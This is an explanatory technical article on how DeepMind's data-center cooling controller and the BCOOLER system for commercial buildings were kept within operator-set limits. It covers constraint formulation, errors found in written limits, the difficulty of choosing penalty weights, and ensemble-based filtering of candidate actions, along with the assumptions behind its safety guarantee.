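# How DeepMind's AI controllers for data-center and commercial cooling were kept within operating limits

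## Cooling plants, their controls and the limits a learned controller must respect

Large buildings and data centers are cooled by a chiller plant, a set of chillers, cooling towers and pumps that makes cold water and sends it to wherever the heat is. A hand-written program normally runs the plant. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that a neural-network controller from Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same parent company, had taken over this job in several Google data centers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related controller, BCOOLER, which the two companies tested at two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

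Both controllers search for the settings that use the least energy, but they must stay within limits set by the people responsible for the plant, such as a maximum water temperature or a minimum pump speed. A bad setting can overheat servers or leave a building without cooling.

### From warm air to the cooling tower

In an office block or a shopping center, the heat comes from sunshine, outdoor air, people, lights and machines. In a data center, it comes almost entirely from the servers and stays fairly steady through the day. Fans blow the warm air over coils that carry chilled water. The water absorbs heat from the air, and pumps return the warmed water to the plant.

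There the water passes through a chiller, a large refrigerating machine. A refrigerant inside the chiller boils at low pressure and absorbs heat from the chilled water. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which then condenses at a higher temperature and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, called condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where fans draw air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the heat leaves with the moist air.

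The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporation alone (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*). A thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, with air moving over it, measures this temperature. On a cold, dry day it is low enough that the tower water can cool the chilled water directly, usually across a heat exchanger, and the compressors can stay off, which engineers call free cooling. On a humid summer day the towers cannot get the water cold enough and the chillers have to run. Gao wrote in 2014, in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, that the chillers at one Google site start only when the towers are already at full capacity.

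### Setpoints and the rules that choose them

Each machine has a local controller that needs a target value, called the setpoint. If a chiller's setpoint is 44°F for the water it sends out, its controller compares the measured water temperature with 44°F and speeds up or slows down the compressor until the two match. This is usually a PID controller, named for the three ways it uses the difference between the measured temperature and the setpoint (proportional, integral and derivative). A cooling tower's controller adjusts fan speed in the same way to hold the temperature of the condenser water.

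Huang, Zuo and Sohn (2017), in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants*, treat these loops as the lower of two levels. The upper level, supervisory control, picks the setpoints and operating modes. In most plants, a rule-based controller does this, using rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues call it by its trade name, the Sequence of Operations (SOO). It is part of the building management system (BMS), the on-site control system that reads the sensors and commands the equipment. BCOOLER replaced the SOO and left the local loops unchanged. It sent the BMS one action every five minutes. At one site, an action consisted of twelve values, including the outgoing water temperature for each chiller, the flow of condenser water and the number of towers to run.

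Fixed rules waste some energy because the best setpoints change with conditions. For example, colder condenser water reduces the compressor's work because the chiller lifts heat across a smaller temperature gap. But colder water requires faster tower fans, and fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Chervonyi and colleagues checked this cube law against readings from a real plant. The combined power of the chiller and tower is lowest at an intermediate fan speed, which depends on the cooling load, the weather and the number of machines running.

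Many plants still hold the condenser water at one temperature. At the campus plant in Washington, D.C., that Huang and colleagues studied, the setpoint was 29.44°C (85°F). They simulated a program that adjusted this setpoint to the expected load and weather, and it reduced the annual energy use of the chillers and towers by up to about 9.67 percent. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a running plant, where the SOO kept the condenser-water setpoint constant and BCOOLER chose lower setpoints on average. The lower setpoints were associated with lower total power. They compared only a few moments, matched for weather, load and equipment, so the comparison illustrates the trade-off but does not measure the overall energy savings.

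With more setpoints, nobody can work through all the combinations by hand. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao gives a simplified example of ten machines with ten settings each, which allow ten billion combinations. Operators can also test only a few of them in a live data center. Gao pointed out in 2014 that load and weather keep changing during any test, and the servers need stable conditions.

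### PUE and kilowatts per ton

Engineers judge the result by two ratios. One is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the energy a whole data center uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.0, all the energy would go to the computers. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 for the company's data centers and an industry average of 1.56. For every 100 kilowatt-hours that reach the computers, Google uses another 9 for cooling, power conversion and other overhead, and the average operator uses another 56.

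PUE combines cooling with lighting and electrical losses, and it has no use in a shopping center. The cooling system alone is commonly measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, lists 1.1 kW per ton as standard, 0.8 as good and 0.6 as better. Lower is better for both measures, but either can improve while total energy consumption grows.

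### From a model of PUE to direct control

Google's work started with a model that predicted PUE. Gao, then an engineer on the data center team, took an online machine learning course in 2013 and built the model as a "20 percent project", using work time that Google gives its staff for their own ideas. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) made it public in May 2014. The model was a neural network with 19 inputs, including the server load, the weather, several setpoints and the number of pumps, towers and chillers running. Gao trained and tested it on about two years of readings taken every five minutes. On the test data, its predictions were off by 0.004 on average, or about 0.4 percent at a PUE of 1.1. This probably understates the model's error somewhat, because Gao shuffled the readings before splitting them, so many test readings had near-identical neighbors in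 the training set, taken five minutes earlier or later.

Engineers used the 2014 model to compare configurations before they changed the plant, but the model did not control any equipment. When electrical work forced one site to reroute about 40 percent of its server traffic for several days, engineers combined simulations with local expertise to choose settings that cut PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration.

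The next system recommended actions, and people reviewed every recommendation and carried it out themselves. It began in 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, when Gao wrote to Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind to propose data centers as another game to play. The networks that followed predicted future PUE, and Google reported that they had cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent in a live test. Two more ensembles, or groups of networks trained for the same prediction, forecast the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour so that engineers could check a recommended action against the operating limits. Later controllers also used separate models for energy use and for the readings subject to limits. Gao recalls in the Sequoia Capital interview that he and the operators at an Iowa site thought the first recommendations were plainly wrong, and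 tried them only because they had already made the trip.

The operators prompted the move to direct control. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted similar savings without the manual work. In the interview, Gao says they were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes to find out what to do.

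DeepMind announced direct control on August 17, 2018. Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, chose an action in the cloud and sent it back to the data center, where the local control system checked it and carried it out. Operators supervised and could take over, but they no longer approved each of the 288 daily decisions. Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30 percent. Luo and colleagues then applied the method, in a system called BCOOLER, to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, where they measured savings of about 9 and 13 percent. These plants were harder to run in some ways, because BCOOLER had to handle several chillers and demand varied with the number of people inside.

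Direct control also removed a safeguard. Under the 2016 system, a person read each recommendation and could ignore it. Once the software acted by itself, limits that an experienced operator would recognize on sight had to be written so that a computer could check them.

### Energy as the objective, limits as constraints

Luo and colleagues state BCOOLER's task as a constrained optimization problem:

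$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{for all } t \in \{0,\dots,T\}$$

$$\text{and}\quad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

Gamble and Gao gave no formula for the data-center controller, but they describe the same kind of problem, minimizing future energy use subject to safety constraints. Luo and colleagues call the two core algorithms similar.

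Time is divided into five-minute steps, indexed by *t*. The state *s<sub>t</sub>* is the list of sensor readings at step *t* (50 for BCOOLER), and the action *a<sub>t</sub>* is the set of values sent to the plant. The goal is to find the policy π, the rule that turns a state into an action. The reward *r<sub>t</sub>* is the negative of the energy the plant uses during the step, so maximizing reward minimizes energy use. The horizon *T* is the number of steps ahead over which energy counts. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight when it is below 1. In practice, Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and stopped counting at a fixed horizon, because facility managers find that easier to understand than discounting. *E*<sub>π</sub> is the expected value under the policy, an average over things that can't be predicted exactly, such as the weather.

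Taken alone, the first line has a useless solution, which is to switch the plant off. The other two lines exclude it.

The second line is the action constraint, which keeps every value in the action between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*. At one site, for instance, the setpoint for each chiller's outgoing water had to be between 40 and 52°F.

The third line is the observation constraint, which applies to future sensor readings. The function *c<sub>s</sub>* reduces the readings from now until a second horizon, *T<sub>c</sub>*, to one number, typically the highest value that a particular sensor reaches. That number must not exceed the limit *u*. For example, a water temperature might have to stay at or below 45°F throughout the horizon. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the function uses the lowest value instead, and the inequality is reversed. The formula has two horizons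 because an action may affect energy use on one time scale and a temperature on another, although in the live trials both horizons were 15 minutes.

Software can guarantee an action constraint because the constraint limits the command itself, which the software can check in full before sending. If the upper bound is 52°F, the controller rejects any action with a setpoint of 53°F, regardless of the weather.

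Keeping a controller's commands within bounds does not guarantee that future temperature readings will stay within their limits, because the controller sends only a setpoint, and the equipment, load and weather together determine the temperature. Huang and colleagues explain that when the load or wet-bulb temperature is high at the Washington plant, the tower fans can run at full speed and still leave the condenser water warmer than its setpoint. Lowering the setpoint further then has no effect. Some actions also have lasting effects, so a controller that waits for a reading to cross its limit may be reacting to a choice it made several steps earlier.

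The controller therefore has to predict the reading, and it can keep within the limit only as well as it predicts. Luo and colleagues claim only that BCOOLER satisfies the observation constraints if its prediction model is correct. They could accept this condition because the sites allowed small violations of the observation constraints, but none of the action constraints. One alternative would have been to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation and let the controller weigh violations against energy savings, but they found it very hard to get anyone to specify the penalties.

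## How operators' limits are written down, and the errors found in them

BCOOLER could stay within a limit only after someone had written it as an inequality. For each site, the team collected these inequalities in a facility configuration, which also listed the sensors the controller could read, the settings it could change and the objective. Luo and colleagues designed the configuration so that the same algorithm could run at different sites. Getting the limits right took a lot of time, and the team was still correcting them after the live experiments began.

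### Twelve settings and 59 limits on them

At one of the two sites, BCOOLER could choose from these values:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Outgoing water temperature of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three settings) | 40 to 52°F each |
| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
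| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 pounds per square inch |

The pressure difference in the last row pushes chilled water out to the building and back.

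The equipment can't hold a setting to arbitrary precision, so the configuration gives each continuous setting a step size, and BCOOLER has to change the setting by a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.5°F, it could move a chiller's setpoint from 44°F to 44.5°F or 43°F, but not to 44.2°F. Luo and colleagues did not publish the real step sizes. For the earlier data-center work, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, gives an example of a valve setting that runs from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, which leaves 21 values to try.

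On their own, the ranges in the table would let BCOOLER run three chillers on one pump. But BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The twelve ranges have two ends each, so they account for at most 24 of the 59 action constraints. The rest presumably tie settings to each other or to conditions at the plant. Luo and colleagues did not publish the full list, but they mention limits that used values picked by the facility manager, and one that stopped chillers from switching on or off more than once every two hours.

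These extra limits exclude most combinations of settings. With four trial values for each continuous setting, the table allows about 7 million combinations. Luo and colleagues put the total at roughly 10 million and report that about 100,000, or about 1%, usually remain once the action constraints apply.

### A temperature limit that moves

In the configuration, each observation constraint must set a bound on a single sensor reading that the controller's actions can affect. The bound can depend on fixed numbers and on other measurements. Outdoor temperature can't be the constrained reading, because the plant can't change it, but the bound on a water temperature can rise or fall with it.

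Some of these bounds were complicated. Luo and colleagues give this example:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}\,(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> is a measured temperature. The other symbols are a mix of measurements and values that the facility manager sets, and they may change over time. Luo and colleagues don't explain what the limit is for. Its shape resembles a reset schedule, a common rule in building control that calls for colder water as the weather gets hotter. The interpretation below treats the limit as a reset schedule, and all the numbers are invented.

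Suppose *o*<sub>1</sub> is the outdoor temperature and *t*<sub>1</sub> is the temperature of the chilled water going to the building. The manager wants the water at 48°F (*l*<sub>1</sub>) when it is 60°F outside (*l*<sub>2</sub>), and at 42°F (*h*<sub>1</sub>) when it is 90°F outside (*h*<sub>2</sub>). The water should never be warmer than 50°F (*h*<sub>3</sub>).

The innermost expression is a straight line between the mild and hot targets. The water target falls by 6°F while the outdoor temperature rises by 30°F, so the slope is −0.2. The inner minimum then caps the line at 48°F, and the maximum keeps it from going below 42°F. Adding 3 gives the plant tolerance around the target, and the outer minimum applies the 50°F ceiling.

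| Outdoor temperature | Value on the line | After the inner minimum and maximum | With 3°F added | Limit on the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50°F | 50°F | 48°F | 51°F | 50°F |
| 75°F | 45°F | 45°F | 48°F | 48°F |
| 100°F | 40°F | 42°F | 45°F | 45°F |

A manager might express all this as "the water can be a bit warmer when it's mild out", but the formula is much easier to get wrong. If someone swaps the two water targets, entering 42 for *l*<sub>1</sub> and 48 for *h*<sub>1</sub>, the inner minimum never exceeds 42, so the maximum is always 48 and the limit is 50°F in all weather. On a 100°F day, the software would accept water 5°F warmer than the manager intended. It would give no error message, because the swapped formula is still a valid inequality.

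Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the limits, though they don't report a swap of this kind. A unit mismatch can make a limit ineffective. For example, water at 10°C (50°F) is too warm for a 45°F limit, but software that compares 10 with 45 will accept it.

### The narrower range in Google's data centers

Google and DeepMind published much less about the limits in the data centers. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao says that the earlier pilot, in which people carried out the recommendations, kept to exactly the constraints operators and engineers already had in place. He mentions the temperature profile, how quickly a chiller could turn on and off, and the minimum pump speeds.

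Gamble and Gao write that Google and DeepMind purposely confined the 2018 direct-control system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. The companies planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This trade was reasonable at the time because people no longer approved each action before it reached the plant.

They did not publish the range or estimate the savings they gave up. Savings were 40 percent in the pilot and averaged about 30 percent under direct control, but the difference can't serve as an estimate because the two figures come from different tests with different baselines.

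Two patents suggest what the limits may have looked like. Evans and colleagues give temperature and pressure as examples of readings to limit, both of which the 2016 system forecast. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a patent application that goes back to a filing of April 2017, describes an acceptable value or range for each setting and an optional limit on how fast the setting changes. In its example, a facility may run at most 10 cooling towers. If 10 are already on and the learned controller proposes turning on another, the control system rejects the proposal. The patents describe designs, so they don't establish which limits the data centers used.

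### Limits that nobody had needed to write

At the commercial sites, the facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a limit. Luo and colleagues found it much harder to get a complete list of limits from them in advance, in a mathematical form that software could use. The managers had never thought about limits in this way.

Managers had not needed to write these limits down before, because a fixed program uses only a small part of what a plant can do. If the program never runs three chillers on one pump, nobody has to forbid it. Gao's rough guess in the Sequoia Capital interview is that data centers have tried only about 0.00001 percent of their possible operating combinations. He adds that operators constantly watch a plant and adjust its rules, so they can handle unusual situations as they arise. BCOOLER searched through about 100,000 combinations every five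 minutes, so the managers had to specify beforehand which ones were unacceptable.

Trane, the facility managers and the BCOOLER team wrote the list of limits to the best of their knowledge before the live experiments. Parts of it were wrong, and many of the errors made it too strict.

BCOOLER sometimes produced no action, so control went back to the rule-based controller. The team found that in these cases the limits had removed every candidate action. They identified the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them.

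A pair of invented limits shows how this can happen. Let *a* be a chiller's setpoint and *r* the temperature of the water returning from the building, both in °F:

$$a \le 44$$

$$a \ge r - 12$$

The first limit caps the setpoint at 44°F so that the water is cold enough to dry the air in a clinic. The second prevents the chiller from cooling the water by more than 12°F in one pass. When the water returns at 54°F, any setpoint from 42 to 44°F satisfies both limits. When it returns at 58°F on a hot afternoon, the second limit requires a setpoint of at least 46°F, so no setpoint satisfies both.

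Each limit is sensible, and together they work on most days, so a person reading the list could easily miss the conflict. Software can detect that no setpoint satisfies every limit, but it can't tell which limit should be relaxed. Somebody has to find out whether the clinic needs 44°F water or whether the chiller can handle a 14°F drop. The BCOOLER team similarly had to ask the facility managers which limits were necessary and whether the list had constrained some settings too much. With 59 action constraints, a conflict can also involve three or four limits even though any two of them are compatible.

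In other cases BCOOLER still had actions to choose from, but the limits had removed good ones. The team regularly compared its decisions with those of the rule-based controller, partly to check that BCOOLER was working properly. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if the limits had allowed it. In these cases the written limits were stricter than the plant's normal operation, so Trane and the team relaxed them.

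Some observation constraints were so tight that both BCOOLER and the rule-based controller violated them. When both controllers exceed a temperature limit, the limit may be at fault rather than BCOOLER, although a bad sensor or a plant short of cooling capacity could produce the same pattern. Luo and colleagues concluded that these limits were too tight and worked with Trane to fix them. They take the rule-based controller's violations as further evidence of how hard it is to write suitable limits for an AI controller.

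These methods find only limits that are too strict. If a limit is missing or too loose, BCOOLER has plenty of actions left, the rule-based controller doesn't break the limit, and the count of violations stays at zero. To catch these errors, someone has to look at what the plant is doing and object. Both the BCOOLER team and Trane could switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, so judging a situation on sight was still useful after the list was written.

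### Why managers could not put a price on violations

Soft limits, which a controller may break but is penalized for breaking, would have made the effects of some of these errors less abrupt. Two conflicting limits would have led to a compromise instead of an empty list of allowed actions, although the conflict might then have gone unnoticed.

Luo and colleagues don't say why penalty values were so hard to get. Part of the reason is probably that BCOOLER's reward is measured in energy, so a penalty has to be on the same scale. Suppose that letting the chilled water run 1°F above its limit saves 5 kilowatt-hours in one five-minute step. The controller will break the limit if the penalty is worth 4 kilowatt-hours, but not if it is worth 6. The savings change with the weather and the load, so a penalty that is large enough in October may be too small in July.

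A facility manager knows that the water should stay below 45°F and that going slightly over for a few minutes does little harm. But the job doesn't require the manager to know how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify letting a clinic get stuffy.

Researchers have met the same difficulty in other uses of machine learning. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) argues that users can sometimes state a soft limit but usually can't reasonably be expected to choose its weight. One of its examples aimed to keep a measure of discrimination below 0.1 on average. The weight that achieved this was about 4.9, but that number was read from a plot of the results for many different weights, so a user would have to know the outcomes before choosing the weight.

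Setting several penalties is harder than setting one because their weights can interact. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) recommends constraints for this reason. A requirement that a classifier find 80 percent of the relevant cases in India means the same thing however many other constraints the classifier has. Likewise, a 45°F limit on water temperature keeps its meaning when a manager adds a limit on flow.

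Finding penalty weights by trial and error also takes many attempts. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated agent had to reach a goal while obeying up to three rules, one of which was to stay out of lava. If the penalty weights were too low, the agent ignored the rules, and if they were too high, it neglected the goal. The search covered seven values for each weight, or 343 combinations for three rules. When the rules included staying out of lava, most of the resulting agents either broke a rule or did poorly at reaching the goal. BCOOLER had 24 observation constraints, and the team had no accurate simulator of the plant, so they would have had to test the weights on occupied buildings.

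Some designers of chiller controllers use penalties. The reward in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines energy use, building temperature and chiller wear in a formula with four weights and three exponents. Someone has to choose all seven numbers, none of which a facility manager could read off a gauge.

Another option is to infer the penalties from the behavior of someone who already makes the trade-offs well, as *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) proposes. The sites had under a year of records from the rule-based controller, a fixed program, and many of its actions were the same throughout. These records would probably reveal little about how much worse a manager considers a large violation than a small one.

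BCOOLER therefore filtered out any action that would break a limit, however much energy the action would save. This made the controller easier to explain, but it also meant that a mistaken limit was enforced as strictly as a correct one.

### When to relax a limit

While an overly strict limit stays in place, the controller saves less energy, and the plant keeps going back to the old rules because of conflicts. If both controllers break a limit every day, the staff may also stop paying attention to violations of it, including the occasional serious one.

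Relaxing limits in response to the optimizer carries a risk. People ask whether limits that block savings are necessary, but they have much less reason to question limits that are too loose. After several rounds, the permitted range will tend to grow, even if everyone is careful and each change looks reasonable.

An optimizer also tends to use the full range it is allowed. Luo and colleagues describe occasions when BCOOLER made the supply water as warm as possible and ran it at its 45°F limit. A plant under hand-written rules might stay at 43°F most of the time, so its operators would have little experience of how the building copes at 45°F. Raising the limit to 47°F could make that the usual temperature, although the staff might think of the extra 2°F as a reserve for emergencies.

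A change to the limits is easiest to defend when it lets the learned controller do what the rule-based controller already does, because the plant has run that way before. Even then the evidence is incomplete, since the rule-based controller may have used the setting for ten minutes in cool weather, while the learned controller might hold it all afternoon in July. To settle a conflict between two limits, the staff also need to know what each limit protects. If a limit guards against something rare, such as a frozen pipe, a few months without trouble don't show that it is unnecessary. Each BCOOLER trial lasted three months, in the season between cooler and warmer weather.

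Trane took part in the changes that Luo and colleagues describe, so the optimizer's builders did not make them alone. Trane knew the equipment and the control system well, but as a partner in the project it also had an interest in good results.

Starting with a narrow range in Google's data centers made it less likely that an error in the limits would let the system enter an unfamiliar state. This is safer where a mistake could overheat thousands of servers, but Gamble and Gao gave no criterion for how much experience justifies each widening of the range.

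Luo and colleagues did not publish which limits they relaxed or by how much. They also could not measure the effect of each fix separately, because the trials were short and conditions kept changing. It is therefore unknown how much of the 9 and 13 percent savings depended on the relaxed limits.

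## Predicting violations and discarding the actions that would cause them

To keep future readings within limits, DeepMind's method predicts the effects of many possible actions, discards those that would break a limit, and chooses among the rest by energy use. The earliest detailed account is the patent filed in January 2017.

### The design in the 2017 patent

Evans and colleagues call a complete combination of settings a slate. One of their examples sets the cooling-tower temperature to 68 degrees, a bypass valve to 27 degrees, the condenser-water pumps to 500 revolutions per minute and the number of running cooling units to 10. The software produces slates by dividing every continuous setting into discrete steps and listing every possible combination.

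The software then feeds each slate, along with the current sensor readings, to a set of constraint models. Each is a network that predicts one reading that has an operating limit, assuming the plant adopts the slate. In the patent's examples, one model predicts the water temperature over the next hour and another predicts the water pressure. The software compares each prediction with a threshold and deletes the slate if any prediction violates its threshold. The remaining slates go to a separate ensemble of efficiency models that predicts future PUE, and the software picks the slate with the best score. Checking the constraints first saves computation because the efficiency models don't score the deleted slates.

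The patent doesn't prove what ran in the data centers. It covers several versions, including some in which people carry out the recommendations and some that minimize water use or the electricity bill instead of PUE. Other publications confirm parts of the design. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports similar forecasts in the 2016 recommendation system. For the 2018 controller, Gamble and Gao confirm that neural networks predicted energy efficiency and temperature for proposed actions, but they don't mention pressure predictions or explain how the controller built its list of actions.

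The 2018 controller probably did not list every combination of settings, although the patent proposes doing so. Gamble and Gao put the number of potential actions in the billions. Seven settings with 21 values each give 1.8 billion combinations, and scoring them all in five minutes would mean running 6 million per second through several networks. Google may have had the computing power, but some form of sampling or pruning seems more likely.

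### How BCOOLER builds its list of candidates

BCOOLER is much better documented, because Luo and colleagues published its decision procedure as pseudocode (Algorithm 1). Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates candidate actions that satisfy the action constraints, predicts the results of each, removes those likely to violate an observation constraint, and sends one of the remaining actions to the plant. It has to finish within one minute so that the sensor readings it uses are still current.

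The number of combinations makes this deadline hard to meet. The total of 10 million is based on only four trial values for each of the seven continuous settings. With eight values for each, the total would be 128 times as large, or more than a billion.

BCOOLER avoids most of this work by building each candidate one setting at a time and applying the relevant action constraints as it goes. Suppose a site requires at least as many condenser-water pumps as cooling towers. This rule excludes three of the nine ways to combine one to three towers with one to three pumps. If BCOOLER applies the rule as soon as it has picked both numbers, it never builds the candidates containing those three pairs, which are a third of the total. Applying all the action constraints this way reduces the list to about 100,000 candidates.

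BCOOLER generates trial values for each continuous setting by drawing random changes from the current value, both upward and downward. The sizes of the changes follow a log-uniform distribution, which makes small changes more likely than large ones. If a setpoint may change by 0.5 to 4°F, for example, a change of 0.5 to 1°F is as likely as one of 1 to 2°F or one of 2 to 4°F. About two-thirds of the trial values therefore lie within 2°F of the current setpoint, which allows fine adjustment, and the rest lie further away in case conditions call for a bigger change.

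If more than 100,000 candidates satisfy the action constraints, BCOOLER keeps a random sample of them. With 250,000 candidates, for example, it would keep each one with a probability of 0.4. The sample may omit the best available action, which can reduce energy savings, but BCOOLER draws a new list of candidates five minutes later, starting from the settings it has just chosen. Sampling can't lead to a violation of an action constraint, because every candidate has already satisfied them all.

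### Twenty-five predictions for each candidate

BCOOLER then combines each candidate's 12 settings with 50 sensor readings of the plant's current state, which are the same for every candidate, and feeds these 62 numbers to its network. The network has 25 outputs, one for energy and one for each of the 24 observation constraints. BCOOLER makes all these predictions with one network, parts of which use only some of the inputs, whereas the patent's design has separate constraint models.

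BCOOLER runs ten copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. It uses the average of their predictions, μ, as its estimate and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. Making these predictions for 100,000 candidates takes a million network evaluations, which produce 25 million numbers. The networks are small, with 128 units per hidden layer, which helps keep the computation within the one-minute limit.

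The training examples come from the plant's records. For each past step, the energy target is the average power the plant used over the following 15 minutes. The target for an observation constraint is the maximum reading in that period if the constraint is an upper limit, or the minimum if it is a lower limit.

The average would hide short violations. Suppose the water temperature over the next three steps is 44.2, 45.3 and 44.6°F. The average, 44.7°F, is within a 45°F limit, but the maximum, 45.3°F, exceeds it.

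The network predicts the reading itself, so if a facility manager lowers the limit from 45 to 44°F, BCOOLER can apply the new limit at the next step with the same network. A network trained to predict "violation" or "no violation" would need new training targets whenever the limit changed.

Luo and colleagues rescaled the targets so that temperatures, flows and energy use were comparable, and trained the network to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Errors of the same size therefore count equally, whether or not they occur near a limit. Predicting 41.5°F when the water reaches 41°F counts as much as predicting 44.7°F when it reaches 45.2°F, although only the second error would allow an action that breaks a 45°F limit.

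BCOOLER retrains the networks every day on all the data collected. A month of data contains about 10,000 examples and each day adds only about 300, so the predictions change gradually. If the water gets too warm on Monday afternoon, Tuesday's training data includes the incident, but only as a handful of examples among thousands.

### Removing candidates and choosing one

A candidate stays on the list only if it passes this test for every upper limit *u*:

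$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

Here μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the predicted maximum of the limited reading, σ<sub>*c*</sub> is the ensemble spread for that prediction, and α sets the size of the safety margin. Luo and colleagues set α to 1, so the margin equals one standard deviation. For a lower limit, BCOOLER subtracts the margin from the predicted minimum, and the result must not fall below the limit.

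BCOOLER usually chooses the survivor with the lowest value of

$$\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$$

where μ<sub>*E*</sub> is the predicted energy use and σ<sub>*E*</sub> its spread. An action with uncertain savings thus ranks below one with similar but more certain savings.

In the following example, the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F. The numbers are invented, and the table shows energy use as average power.

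| Candidate | Predicted maximum water temperature | Spread | Sum | Predicted power | Spread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.1°F | 0.3°F | 43.4°F | 410 kW | 5 kW | 415 kW |
| B | 44.2°F | 0.4°F | 44.6°F | 402 kW | 18 kW | 420 kW |
| C | 44.7°F | 0.6°F | 45.3°F | 385 kW | 6 kW | 391 kW |
| D | 45.6°F | 0.2°F | 45.8°F | 371 kW | 5 kW | 376 kW |

BCOOLER removes D because its predicted temperature is above the limit. It also removes C, whose predicted temperature of 44.7°F is acceptable but rises above the limit, to 45.3°F, when the margin is added. That leaves A and B. B has the lower predicted power, but the networks' predictions for B vary more, so BCOOLER chooses A.

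Without the temperature limit, BCOOLER would have chosen D and used about 39 kW less. Some of that difference was due to caution rather than the limit itself. If the prediction for C was accurate, the plant could have saved 25 kW and stayed within 45°F.

In about 5 percent of steps, or roughly 14 times a day, BCOOLER explores instead. It subtracts the spread from the predicted energy use, which favors actions that might turn out to be better than expected, and then picks a survivor at random with a probability that depends on its score:

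$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = -\mu_E(a_i) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a_i)$$

The constant β, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.01, determines how strongly BCOOLER favors better scores. In the example, A now counts as 405 kW and B as 384 kW, so B is more likely to be chosen. If the scores are in kilowatts, which the paper doesn't specify, BCOOLER would pick B about 55 percent of the time and A about 45 percent. It would never pick C or D, because it explores only among actions that passed the test.

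### What the method guarantees

BCOOLER's guarantee for the observation constraints holds only if its prediction model is correct. To see what that requires, let *c* be the maximum that the reading actually reaches after the chosen action. Then

$$c \le \mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u \quad \text{together imply} \quad c \le u$$

BCOOLER checks the second inequality before it sends the action. The first is an assumption that the model won't underestimate the maximum by more than the margin. If it does, the guarantee no longer applies. An overestimate doesn't reduce safety.

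The guarantee needs predictions that are correct for each particular afternoon, but a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average result. Suppose an action leads to a maximum of 44.4°F on half of all similar afternoons and 45.2°F on the other half, depending on how many people come into the building. The prediction that minimizes squared error is 44.8°F. If all ten networks predict that value, the action passes the test, and the temperature then exceeds the 45°F limit half the time. Because weather and occupancy are partly random, no model can reliably make the predictions the guarantee needs.

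Choosing actions for their low predicted energy use also makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break a limit and the test catches 99.9 percent of them, leaving fifty. Warmer chilled water usually saves compressor power, so these fifty will tend to be among the candidates with the lowest predicted energy use, and BCOOLER picks from those. The error rate can therefore be much higher for the actions it sends than for candidates in general. This problem is common when software optimizes against a learned model, and it is a good reason to add a safety margin even when the model's average error is small.

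The guarantee also covers only the next 15 minutes, so an action at 10:00 can pass the test even if it will push the water over the limit at 10:25. BCOOLER will make several more decisions before then, but they may come too late to prevent the violation because some of the equipment responds slowly.

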